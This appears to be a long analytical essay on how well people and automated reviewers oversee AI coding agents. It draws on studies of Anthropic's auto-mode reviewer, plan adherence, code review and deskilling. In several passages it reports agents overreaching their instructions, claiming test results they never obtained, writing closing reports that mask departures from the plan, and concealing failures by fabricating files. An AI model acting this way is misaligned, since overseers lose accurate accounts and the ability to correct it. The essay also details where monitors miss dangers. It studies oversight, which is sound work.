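The program that outperformed the testers is a language model that judges what the agent's proposed action would do and whether the user authorised it. According to Anthropic's description from March 2026, it receives the user's messages and the proposed action, but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. More than twenty default rules cover dangers such as destroying data, sending it outside the organisation or weakening security.

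In one case from Anthropic's records, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared group of computers. The agent looked for jobs with similar names and tried to delete the closest match. Auto mode would block this action because the job might have belonged to a colleague. A person who saw only the delete command would need to know whose job it was to make the same decision.

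The reviewer works in two stages. A fast first stage answers yes or no and is meant to block too much. If it objects, a slower second stage reasons about the same action before deciding. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data:

| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
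|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts wrongly blocked actions from about 850 to 40 in 10,000, but more than doubles the share of overreaching actions that get through. Anthropic accepted more missed dangers in exchange for fewer interruptions. A company that cared only about safety could have used just the first stage, though its users might then have turned auto mode off.

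In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing program identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Consent is difficult for a program to judge from the conversation alone. It should be what users judge best, since they know what they meant, but only if they read the approval request.

The 17% miss rate is imprecise because it comes from only 52 overreaching actions, of which the reviewer missed about nine. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%.

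Anthropic drew the 52 cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore leaves out any action that nobody noticed, and the reviewer might do better or worse on those. Employees had refused some of the 52 at the prompt, so the human catch rate on this set was well above zero. Anthropic didn't say how many they refused, which would have made a useful comparison with the testers.

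Anthropic has since changed the reviewer. Anthropic's August article reports that the safety company Apollo Research tested the reviewer with artificial attacks for two weeks, and that the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7% after improvements. These attacks were more malicious than anything the agent would normally do, so these figures don't replace the 17%.

The article also reports an outside evaluation in which none of 720 attempts to hijack Anthropic's newest models through instructions hidden in outside content succeeded in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the reviewer works, because the models resisted nearly all such attempts on their own. With no permission checks at all, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded, which is less than one in 720.

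The software company Gusto found that the reviewer blocked something in about 10% of sessions, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the reviewer is "doing real work". But the figure could be that high even if the agent never did anything dangerous. If the reviewer wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session with 26 of them has a 10% chance of at least one block.

### Did manual approval lead to more harm in real sessions?

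Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and again from 0 to 10 for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Overwriting a temporary file scored 0 for severity, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10.

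Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of at least level 7 that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher in manual sessions at every severity level Anthropic tested. The testers in the experiment had nothing to lose, but these sessions involved real projects and real damage, so a lack of stakes can't explain the difference.

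But both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and the flagging may have worked differently in the two modes. Suppose users ran 100,000 sessions in each mode, and serious harm occurred in 24 sessions in each mode. If the safety systems flagged 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions, including all those with serious harm, the shares would be 24 / 381 = 6.3% and 24 / 1,000 = 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally dangerous. This could happen if, for example, a session was flagged whenever the reviewer blocked an attempt. To rule this out, Anthropic would need to publish how many sessions users ran in each mode and how many of them it flagged.

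Users also chose their own mode, and auto mode was still an opt-in preview in May and June. Anthropic was advising people to review high-stakes work themselves, and anyone who followed that advice would have used manual approval on the systems where a mistake scores 7 or more. Manual sessions would then contain more serious harm even if people were better than auto mode at catching it.

Some harmful commands in manual sessions may have run without anyone being asked, because broad allow rules still apply there. It is fair to count those commands against manual mode as people actually use it, but they don't show what people catch when they are asked.

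In the same article, Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The experiment that found a human catch rate of 13.6% did not test that kind of review. An engineer who checks three changes to a live database in a day is less likely to get used to the prompts, knows the system and will have to deal with the consequences. The older research gives good reasons to expect a higher catch rate under those conditions, though nobody has measured how much higher it is when people review agents' actions.

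An engineer who approves every routine command all day to see those three changes is in the same position as the testers. Chad Kunsman at Gusto avoids this by switching to manual checks only for live systems.

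## What do people catch when they review plans, records and finished work?

People who don't approve every command can still check an agent's plan before it starts, the record of what it did, or the work it hands over. These reviews happen less often than permission prompts and leave more time for each decision. Anthropic's testers, who caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, were trying to finish a coding job when the prompts appeared, whereas someone reviewing a plan or a finished change is supposed to be focused on the review.

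### Why people reject so many plans

Claude Code users reject far more plans (39%) than single permission requests (3%), but Anthropic's figures don't show why. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers who used coding agents at work. Many described planning as a negotiation, in which they asked the agent why it proposed two components instead of one, or told it which of several workable approaches they preferred. Each round may count as a rejected plan.

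We can't work out from the 39% rejection rate what share of faulty plans reviewers catch, because Anthropic didn't report which plans were faulty or whether the mistake was gone from the version the user finally accepted. If 10 plans in every 100 contained a serious mistake, a reviewer who rejected 39 might reject all 10 faulty plans or none of them. A reviewer who judged plans purely by taste would reject about four of the faulty ones by chance, and the revised versions would probably contain the same mistakes.

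Reviewing a plan is also a poor way to catch some faults, because the agent often makes the important decision later. In the billing example, the agent might discover that some records lack a postcode only after opening the database. If its plan said "make the customer query faster", even a careful reviewer would have had no reason to object.

### Agents depart from their plans

Approving a good plan helps only if the agent follows it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared stated plans with logs of what agents did in 2,646 real coding sessions. On average, agents skipped 27.7% of the steps they had announced.

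This figure is approximate. The comparison used six broad types of action, such as reading, writing and running commands, so an agent that planned to edit one file and edited another could still count as having followed its plan. But the model that extracted the plans from the agents' messages also listed some steps the agents had never stated, including 33 of the 171 steps that the researchers checked by hand.

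Departing from a plan can be sensible. Agents learn things as they work, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found no link between how far an agent strayed and whether the developer later changed or removed its code. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) studied 21,120 attempts to fix software bugs, most of them by agents told to follow a plan of finding the bug, reproducing it, repairing it and testing the repair. Models that followed the plan more closely generally fixed more bugs, with one possible exception. But in some cases, an agent wrote a faulty test to reproduce the bug and then repeatedly failed its own test. Without the plan, the same model skipped reproducing the bug and fixed it.

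Agents follow long plans less reliably than short ones. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) gave three models their own plans as guidance and checked whether the models completed every step in the declared order. The models did so in 12% to 25% of runs on a benchmark of real software bugs. The rate was 33% to 48% for the shortest plans and at most 4% for plans with more than ten steps, although few plans were that long.

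This test is strict because one skipped step counts as failure. An agent with an independent 90% chance of following each step would complete a three-step plan 73% of the time and a ten-step plan 35% of the time. The models were also fairly small, and the strongest models of late 2026 may do better.

An agent may drop the step that mattered most to the person who approved the plan. Suppose a developer spots the risk in 20% of faulty plans and adds a step to prevent it, such as "include customers without a postcode". If the agent drops this step as often as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's agents dropped theirs, the review prevents only 0.2 × 0.723, or about 14%, of the faults. An agent may be more likely to follow a step the user added than one it wrote itself, but none of these studies tested that. Liu and colleagues found that repeating the plan to the agent every five steps led to fewer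 departures from it and more successful repairs.

### Reading what the agent did

A reviewer can check whether the agent kept to the plan by reading the record of its actions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find mistakes this way. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The participants used Magentic-UI, an agent that works through a web browser and shows its plan, each action and a series of screenshots.

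In the first study, people supervised several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 finished attempts gave a wrong answer. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the child price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the correct answer. Participants also complained that the record was long and repetitive, especially when they came back to it after doing something else.

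The second study tried shorter summaries. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written explanation linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each format was tested on different tasks, which may account for some of the differences. But people who approved a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because a good sequence of steps looks the same whether or not the agent carried out each step correctly.

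For the third study, the researchers added the list of requirements and assumptions to the full record, with links from each item to the evidence. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the original one. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts in this table follow from the averages that the researchers published:

| | Original record | New interface |
|---|---|---|
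| Wrong answers that people recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers that people accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| All correct judgements | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new interface didn't raise the catch rate. Accuracy rose slightly because people accepted two correct answers that had been rejected with the original record. People found mistakes faster with the new interface, but those who missed a mistake were more confident that the answer was right. The size of that increase in confidence is very uncertain because there were only 11 missed mistakes per interface.

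One likely reason is that the interface put a green tick beside each requirement the agent reported meeting. The researchers prepared these ticks by hand, but a requirement got a tick even when the agent's report was wrong. The ticks therefore made the agent's mistakes more convincing to people who relied on the ticks.

### The plan as a stand-in for the work

These participants knew that their job was to judge the answer. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in the summer of 2025 had other work to do, and they rarely watched an agent while it ran. Afterwards they spot-checked its work by skimming its summary, looking over the names of new functions or running the tests. Several treated passing tests as proof that the code was right.

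Some also treated the plan as a stand-in for the work. One said they looked only at the plan and the result and didn't care what the agent did in between. Another read every line of a feature written in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, and released it after deciding it "looked legit". A third gave the same task to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, but agreement is weak evidence if both tend to make the same mistakes.

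Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and most of the 17 gave their agents small tasks, so other developers may behave differently. One developer read and approved every line because colleagues would rely on that person's knowledge of the code. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to having more work than anyone could check in full. This seems right, but necessary shortcuts can still miss most faults.

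Using the plan as a stand-in is risky because the agent also writes the closing report. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that a typical session contained 59 actions and a closing report with four claims. On average, the reports referred to about one action in eleven. A useful summary has to leave out most of the log, so the omissions alone are not a fault. But while reports tended to match the log when the agent had followed its plan, they resembled the plan more closely the further the agent had departed from it.

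A developer who compares the report with the plan may therefore find that they agree even though the agent did something else. The researchers don't know why this happens and found no evidence of intent. Their measure compares the order of broad types of action, which is crude for a report with only four claims. However, the pattern remained after they allowed for the lengths of the plan, log and report.

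Some agents reported results with no basis in the log. One reported "All tests pass" after searching through the test files but never running them. The researchers checked 99 claimed results against the logs by hand and found no supporting action for 63 (64%). They had deliberately drawn the sample from different categories, so this percentage is not an estimate of how often agents make unsupported claims. They had also used a language model to check the same claims, and it accepted 37 of the 63. A company that automates this comparison could easily end up with a reviewer that accepts too many unsupported claims.

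### Could a program tell people where to look?

Another approach is to have a model read the history and point out the few decisions that a person should verify. AgentMonBench tests this ability, partly with the 500 silent faults that Sun and colleagues planted. Another part uses real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had decided. The model sees only what happened before the objection and has to identify the decision and the evidence for it.

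Sun and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. They also wrote a program that groups the evidence by related behaviour before the model reads it, which improved most scores. Even with this program, no model scored above 0.73 out of 1 on any measure for planted faults, or above 0.61 on any measure for real sessions. The real sessions leave out decisions that should have worried the user but went unnoticed.

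A list of decisions could still save a reviewer a lot of reading. In the billing example, the developer needs the sentence "the new query excludes customers without a postcode". But these scores measure what models find, and a person still has to judge whether each decision matters. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study, better-organised evidence didn't help people catch more mistakes, which is a reason to test that judgement separately.

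### An experiment on finished code

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) separates three things people may mean when they say somebody reviewed the work. *Perceived oversight* is how carefully and successfully reviewers think they checked. *Behavioural oversight* is what an observer can see them do, such as reading code or running tests. *Effective oversight* is whether they found the fault and fixed it. The experiment measured all three in the same people.

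Thirty-six participants each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In another two, the code had a fault that the automatic checks missed. In the remaining two, the code had a fault that made the checks fail, and a comment explained what was wrong. Participants could edit the code, run it with their own examples and question the agent. The code had to pass the checks before they could hand it in, but the researchers told them that the checks covered only basic functions.

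Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults for which the researchers had a result, or 39%. The researchers traced how far each review got:

| Where the review ended | Number of reviews |
|---|---|
| The participant relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| They made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| They tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
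| They produced evidence of the fault but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| They recognised the fault but didn't fix it | 4 |
| They fixed the fault | 28 |

In 29 of the 43 failures, the participant never tested a specific way the code might be wrong. Most of these participants did check something, but their checks could not have exposed the fault. In one task, which was to add up what gym members owed, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this. A charge and an equal refund should leave a balance of zero, so a participant who entered both would have seen that the result was wrong. Asking the agent to "check the code" leaves the agent to think of that test.

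Nine of 12 people fixed the refund fault. In another task, the code merged two classes whenever one began exactly when the other ended, and only one of 12 people fixed that. The overall figure of 39% therefore depends heavily on which faults the researchers chose, so it is not a reliable estimate of the catch rate of code review in general.

### Confidence, time and activity

Participants who missed a fault were usually sure of their work. After 34 of the 43 failed reviews (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher after successful reviews, so asking reviewers how confident they were would have revealed almost nothing about whether the code worked.

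Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when the researchers compared ratings from the same person. Sixteen people fixed one silent fault and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking almost a point higher for the one they fixed. The same rating from two reviewers can mean different things, because some people rate all their checking as thorough.

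Successful reviews took an average of 10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8 for unsuccessful ones. Some of the difference is probably time spent repairing the fault after finding it, so it doesn't follow that another five minutes would have made the failed reviews succeed. People spent longer on average on the merged-classes task than on the refunds task, but almost all of them missed the fault in it.

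People who succeeded also spent more of their time not typing, 62% compared with 43%. They may have been reading or thinking, though the recordings can't confirm it. Typing speed, cursor movement, eye movements and heart rate didn't reliably distinguish good reviews from bad ones. Software that judged reviewers by how busy they looked could easily give lower scores to the better ones.

### Does a visible failure make people more careful?

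A failed check might make people more suspicious of whatever the agent produces next. Participants fixed a silent fault in 12 of 24 cases (50%) when it came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but in 1 of 11 (9.1%) when a correct task came in between. This would fit older research on complacency, in which people stopped checking automation that had been working steadily.

The evidence is thin because only six people supplied the 11 results. One success in 11 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 41%, even before accounting for the fact that most of these people contributed two results each. Dissanayake and colleagues also report a 40% success rate for all 35 reviews that followed a visible failure, which means 14 successes, but the counts for the two groups, 12 and 1, add up to 13. If the missing success belongs to the smaller group, its rate doubles to 18%. Across the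 whole experiment, people did no better after a visible failure than before one, and the researchers call the short-lived effect suggestive.

Participants improved more clearly after they saw how their first three solutions had performed. They fixed 10 of 36 silent faults in the first half of the experiment and 18 of 35 in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checking, but more of them recognised the fault when they saw evidence of it. Practice may explain part of the improvement. Their confidence stayed high throughout, including after reviews that failed.

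The participants were aged 19 to 35 and mostly of intermediate skill. Most developers at work would have some advantages over them, such as knowing their own projects, facing real consequences and being able to ask a colleague. One participant admitted making less effort because the tasks felt unimportant. But participants also had more reason to look for faults than developers whose agent is usually right. Two tasks in three had a fault, a far higher rate than at work, and participants knew that passing the checks wasn't enough.

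### When a company doubles its output

Outside the laboratory, nobody knows how many faults reach each reviewer, so companies measure other things. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. Ten months later, the average developer was producing 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025.

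Review changed a great deal over the same period:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Reviewed by a program | 19% | 84% |

The company as a whole was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests, because the number of developers had also grown. For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, there were about 310 in the later one. The number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99, a ninefold increase. The number on which a reviewer commented rose from about 39 to about 65, so people were doing more substantive reviewing than before, but not nearly enough to keep up with the growth in pull requests.

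Other companies show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations and found that people typically reviewed a smaller share of pull requests made with AI than of others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had written on all changes in early 2024. Comments had also declined on changes with no sign of AI use, to 46% of the same early 2024 rate.

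Even the remaining comments overstate how much people are reviewing. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that, among agent-written pull requests that received any review, 57.6% were reviewed only by other agents, 8.1% only by people, and the rest by both. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent. The study also notes that people may read code without commenting, so a missing comment doesn't prove that nobody looked.

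### What a revert rate can show

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that reverted, or undid, an earlier change fell slightly. It should have risen if less human review had let many more faults through. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix within two weeks than with a new feature.

This is useful evidence because if the new arrangement had let through many changes that crashed the product or broke a main feature, developers would have noticed quickly and reverted many of them. He and his colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, and their figures support that.

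For a revert to happen, though, somebody has to notice a problem, trace it to a particular change and decide to undo that change rather than repair it. Suppose 1,000 changes contain 40 silent faults, and people eventually notice and revert one in ten of those that get past review. Another 15 reverts happen for unrelated reasons. If reviewers catch half of the silent faults, 20 get through and the company makes 15 + 2 = 17 reverts. If reviewers catch none, 40 get through and it makes 15 + 4 = 19. The catch rate falls from 50% to zero, but the revert rate rises only from 1.7% to 1.9%.

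A company watching that number would probably attribute the difference to chance. The missing bills might not affect the number at all, because no one would revert a change that seemed to be working. Looking for bug fixes within two weeks wouldn't help either if the company sends bills monthly.

The flat revert rate has at least three explanations. The automated reviewer may have caught what people used to catch. The extra faults may have been silent ones that nobody had found by April 2026. Or the earlier human reviews may have caught few serious faults, in which case the company lost little by doing fewer of them. With their data, He and colleagues can't distinguish between these explanations, and they say their measures miss defects, incidents and code that will be hard to maintain.

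Tracing known bugs back to the changes that introduced them allows more time for problems to appear. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) used this method and found that agents' pull requests were less likely than people's to have introduced a bug, although the difference was statistically significant in only one of the periods compared. This is mildly reassuring about the quality of agents' code, but the method only counts bugs that somebody has found.

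Bugs get past human review, and programs can find many of them. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) collected bugs that people had confirmed and fixed, then gave automated reviewers the pull requests that had introduced them. Counting only its five most important comments on each pull request, the best reviewer identified 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before merging and 64.2% of those they had found only afterwards. Both percentages cover only bugs that somebody eventually found, which might exclude a fault like the missing bills.

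## Does supervising agents wear down the ability to supervise them?

Most of the experiments on reviewing plans, records and finished code tested people only once, so they did not track changes in skill. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising agents makes people less skilled at supervising them.

Mitchell and colleagues start from Bainbridge's point that operators lose abilities they no longer use. Writing a billing program requires people to look for evidence, compare approaches and doubt their own first answer. People who approve an agent's version do much less of this, and Mitchell and colleagues think that these reviewers gradually get worse at it. The reviewers then take more of the agent's work on trust, which gives them even less practice.

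This position paper relies on other people's studies and reports no experiment of its own. Some of those studies are only distantly related to the question. One found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which doesn't show that a developer has become worse at finding bugs.

The paper also combines processes that work at very different speeds. A developer may tire during an afternoon of approvals, lose skill over months of delegating, or start a career with agents and never acquire the skill. Rest cures tiredness and practice may bring back a lost skill, but someone who never had the skill would need to learn it from scratch.

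### Tiredness, and whether people adapt

Anthropic's testers refused a smaller share of dangerous commands late in a session than early on, which is the clearest sign of decline within a session. If tiredness caused that drop, a break would probably reverse it, as it did for Mackworth's clock-watchers. Developers surveyed and interviewed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) also reported fatigue from the growing amount of code to review. One said developers kept asking when they were supposed to do their own work.

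But supervising agents for longer can also make people better at it. In Dissanayake and colleagues' silent-fault experiment, participants fixed nearly twice the share of faults after seeing their early results.

This gives some support to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise in the middle of a long plan. They add that agents are changing faster than people can learn their weaknesses. A more basic problem is that people at work rarely get the feedback that Dissanayake's participants got, so they have less reason to change.

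Developers' own accounts are mixed. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) questioned developers at two points in time. One said that six months earlier they had checked the tools' work "a lot more cautiously". Another reported spending more time than before checking whether code was correct and secure.

### What airline pilots forget

Researchers have to switch the automation off to find out whether a skill has faded. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) did this with 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots had flown an average of 17,844 hours, 73% of those hours in aircraft with a flight management computer, which steers the plane along a programmed route.

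The pilots had lost little of their manual flying skill, although only two of the 16 said they even sometimes practised without both the autopilot and the display that tells pilots how to steer. On the arrival, they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed in seven of 48 cases without these aids, compared with four of 48 on autopilot, a difference that could be due to chance.

The pilots had much more trouble keeping track of the flight. When they had to navigate by radio beacon, 15 of the 16 could tune the beacon and fly to it. But four failed to set the final approach course printed on their chart, seven misjudged where to abandon the landing by two nautical miles or more, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot made none of the errors the researchers counted.

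The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the system that warns of such failures. Nearly every pilot remarked that something was wrong. But 12 of the 16 followed a faulty altimeter until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude, even though the cockpit had working ones. When the airspeed readings were false, 15 pilots flew slowly enough to trigger the stall warning, and eight of them triggered it at least four times.

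So the weak point was working out what was wrong and what to do about it. Some of Dissanayake's participants had the same problem, producing evidence of a fault without recognising it. This is worrying for agent supervision, which consists almost entirely of this kind of thinking.

Casner and colleagues couldn't measure how much skill the pilots had lost, because they didn't test the same pilots before they had flown with automation or compare them with pilots who had flown without it. The pilots did say they had once trained thoroughly in beacon navigation and no longer practised it. Those whose thoughts wandered more from the flight also made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who actively follow what the automation does keep their skills better, but easily distracted people might navigate worse anyway.

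The finding about manual control is also less reassuring than it looks, because *Flying the Needles* (2016), a larger study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, concluded that automation does erode fine control of the aircraft.

### Did AI make doctors worse at finding growths?

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) followed 19 experienced endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, at four Polish centres. These doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and from then on the date of an examination determined whether the doctor had AI help. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the change with those done without AI in the three months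 after it.

Doctors found at least one adenoma in 22.4% of colonoscopies (145 of 648), down from 28.4% (226 of 795). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such decline in Norway. Their 13 endoscopists performed 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted polyps of at least 5 millimetres instead of adenomas, so only the changes within each row of this table are comparable:

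| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Polish doctors found adenomas less often with AI than they had without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some trials exaggerate the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors AI has already made worse. But the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Poland had suspended its screening programme, so the centres took more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

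If the decline was real, it was very fast for doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and focused when working without AI. In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that doctors who rely on AI to spot growths may shift their attention to other parts of the examination. Both would be changes of habit, which are probably easier to reverse than a loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter.

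The Norwegian result is consistent with a temporary effect, because Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors after taking the AI away, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. But it doesn't rule out lasting harm. The experienced group's rate could have fallen to about 23% within the margin of error, and those doctors may never have relied on the AI, since it didn't help them find more. The less experienced doctors were still learning throughout, which could have hidden a loss of skill. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one.

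### How much does a reviewer's skill matter?

There seems to be no comparable study of developers before and after a long period of supervising agents. Dissanayake and colleagues' data do show how much a loss of skill could cost:

| Self-rated skill in Python | Participants | Silent faults fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 6 | 16.7% |
| Intermediate | 23 | 39.1% |
| Advanced | 7 | 57.1% |

There were few beginners and advanced programmers, so their percentages represent only about two faults out of 12 and eight out of 14, respectively. The overall link between skill and success was only narrowly statistically significant (*p* = 0.041).

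These figures show that programming skill matters for oversight, but not that using agents erodes that skill. The study compared different people at one time, and the beginners had yet to acquire the skill. Experience with agents had no detectable link to success. Frequent users should have done worse if using agents quickly destroyed the ability to check the agents' work, or better if people adapted simply by using them. However, with 36 participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

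One person interviewed before the experiment said that their coding skills were "getting rusty because I generate everything from AI". But people can misjudge their own skills, as participants in the experiment did when they were confident in faulty code.

Better tools might compensate for weaker skills. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that an explanation helps only people who can judge it, and can lead others to trust a wrong answer. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' improved record of an agent's work had a similar effect. People caught no more wrong answers and were more confident about the ones they missed. This objection applies less to a program that does the checking itself. Anthropic's automated reviewer caught dangerous commands at the same rate late in a session as early on, regardless of the person's state. But a person still has to recognise problems the program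 doesn't look for, such as the missing bills.

### People who learn with AI from the start

The strongest evidence that AI interferes with learning comes from *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). The researchers recruited 52 regular Python users, more than half with at least seven years' coding experience. None had used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and a random half could use a chat assistant capable of writing the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

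The group with AI wasn't significantly faster and scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, about 15% of the marks (the paper gives 17%). The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, the skill closest to oversight. People without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own, which is probably how they learned.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted people with AI into six patterns:

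| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
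| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The first and last rows describe nearly the same way of working, except that the people in the last row asked questions afterwards. These groups are too small to establish that asking a few questions would protect a learner. People also chose their own approach, so those curious enough to ask questions might have learned more anyway.

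The random assignment makes the overall gap more trustworthy, but the study covered one library, and participants took the quiz straight after the tasks. Most were experienced programmers learning something new, not people new to the profession. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to harm learning more than a chat assistant does, because people can use agents with less thought, but they didn't test this.

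A second experiment had a similar result. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available on request, then alone again. Those who had asked for AI did worse at the end, though people who were already struggling may have been more likely to ask. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) examined the records of 10,419 users of a programming contest site. Its results are consistent with some people using AI instead of practising and others using it to practise better.

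Newcomers also learn from the colleagues who review their code. In the *Level Up!* survey, 62% of developers agreed that code review had become less of an opportunity for mentoring, partly because some of the exchanges now go through agents.

It will be hard to tell how far this has gone across the profession. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that controlled experiments can measure learning only in small groups, and that companies' usage data, which cover huge numbers of people, don't show what anyone has learned. It also states that current evidence doesn't prove that AI is eroding learning at scale. Medicine has the same gap. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* combined five trials and found that AI helped trainees while they used it, but left open how well they would later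 work without it.

### Could careless approvals train worse agents?

Mitchell and colleagues also describe how a decline in human oversight could affect the agents. Companies commonly train language models on human feedback, and they judge agents partly by whether users object to the results. A tired supervisor approves quickly, especially if the agent's explanation reads well. If the company counts that approval as a success, training will favour whatever led to it, such as a confident summary or a simplified plan. Supervisors then see less that would make them stop and think, so they approve more, even if nobody intended this.

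In the billing example, suppose the agent has skipped the customers without a postcode. The developer rejects the change if the agent's report mentions this, and otherwise approves it unless they find the fault themselves. If the report leaves it out, a developer who catches faults as often as Dissanayake's advanced programmers would approve the change 43% of the time, compared with 83% at the beginners' rate. Training on approvals would therefore reward the omission either way, but nearly twice as often with beginners.

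Nobody appears to have observed the whole of this feedback loop. Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential" and cite evidence for only some of its parts, such as that users prefer chatbots that agree with them and that some agents have concealed failures by fabricating files. Neither finding shows that careless approvals caused the behaviour. To show that, researchers would need to know which approvals a company used in training, and whether later versions of the agent received more approvals without doing better work.

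Mitchell and colleagues also note that companies increasingly train models on feedback from other models, which they think further weakens human correction. But this would also weaken the feedback loop they describe, because the agent would be trained on fewer careless human approvals.

### Would more reliable agents need less supervision?

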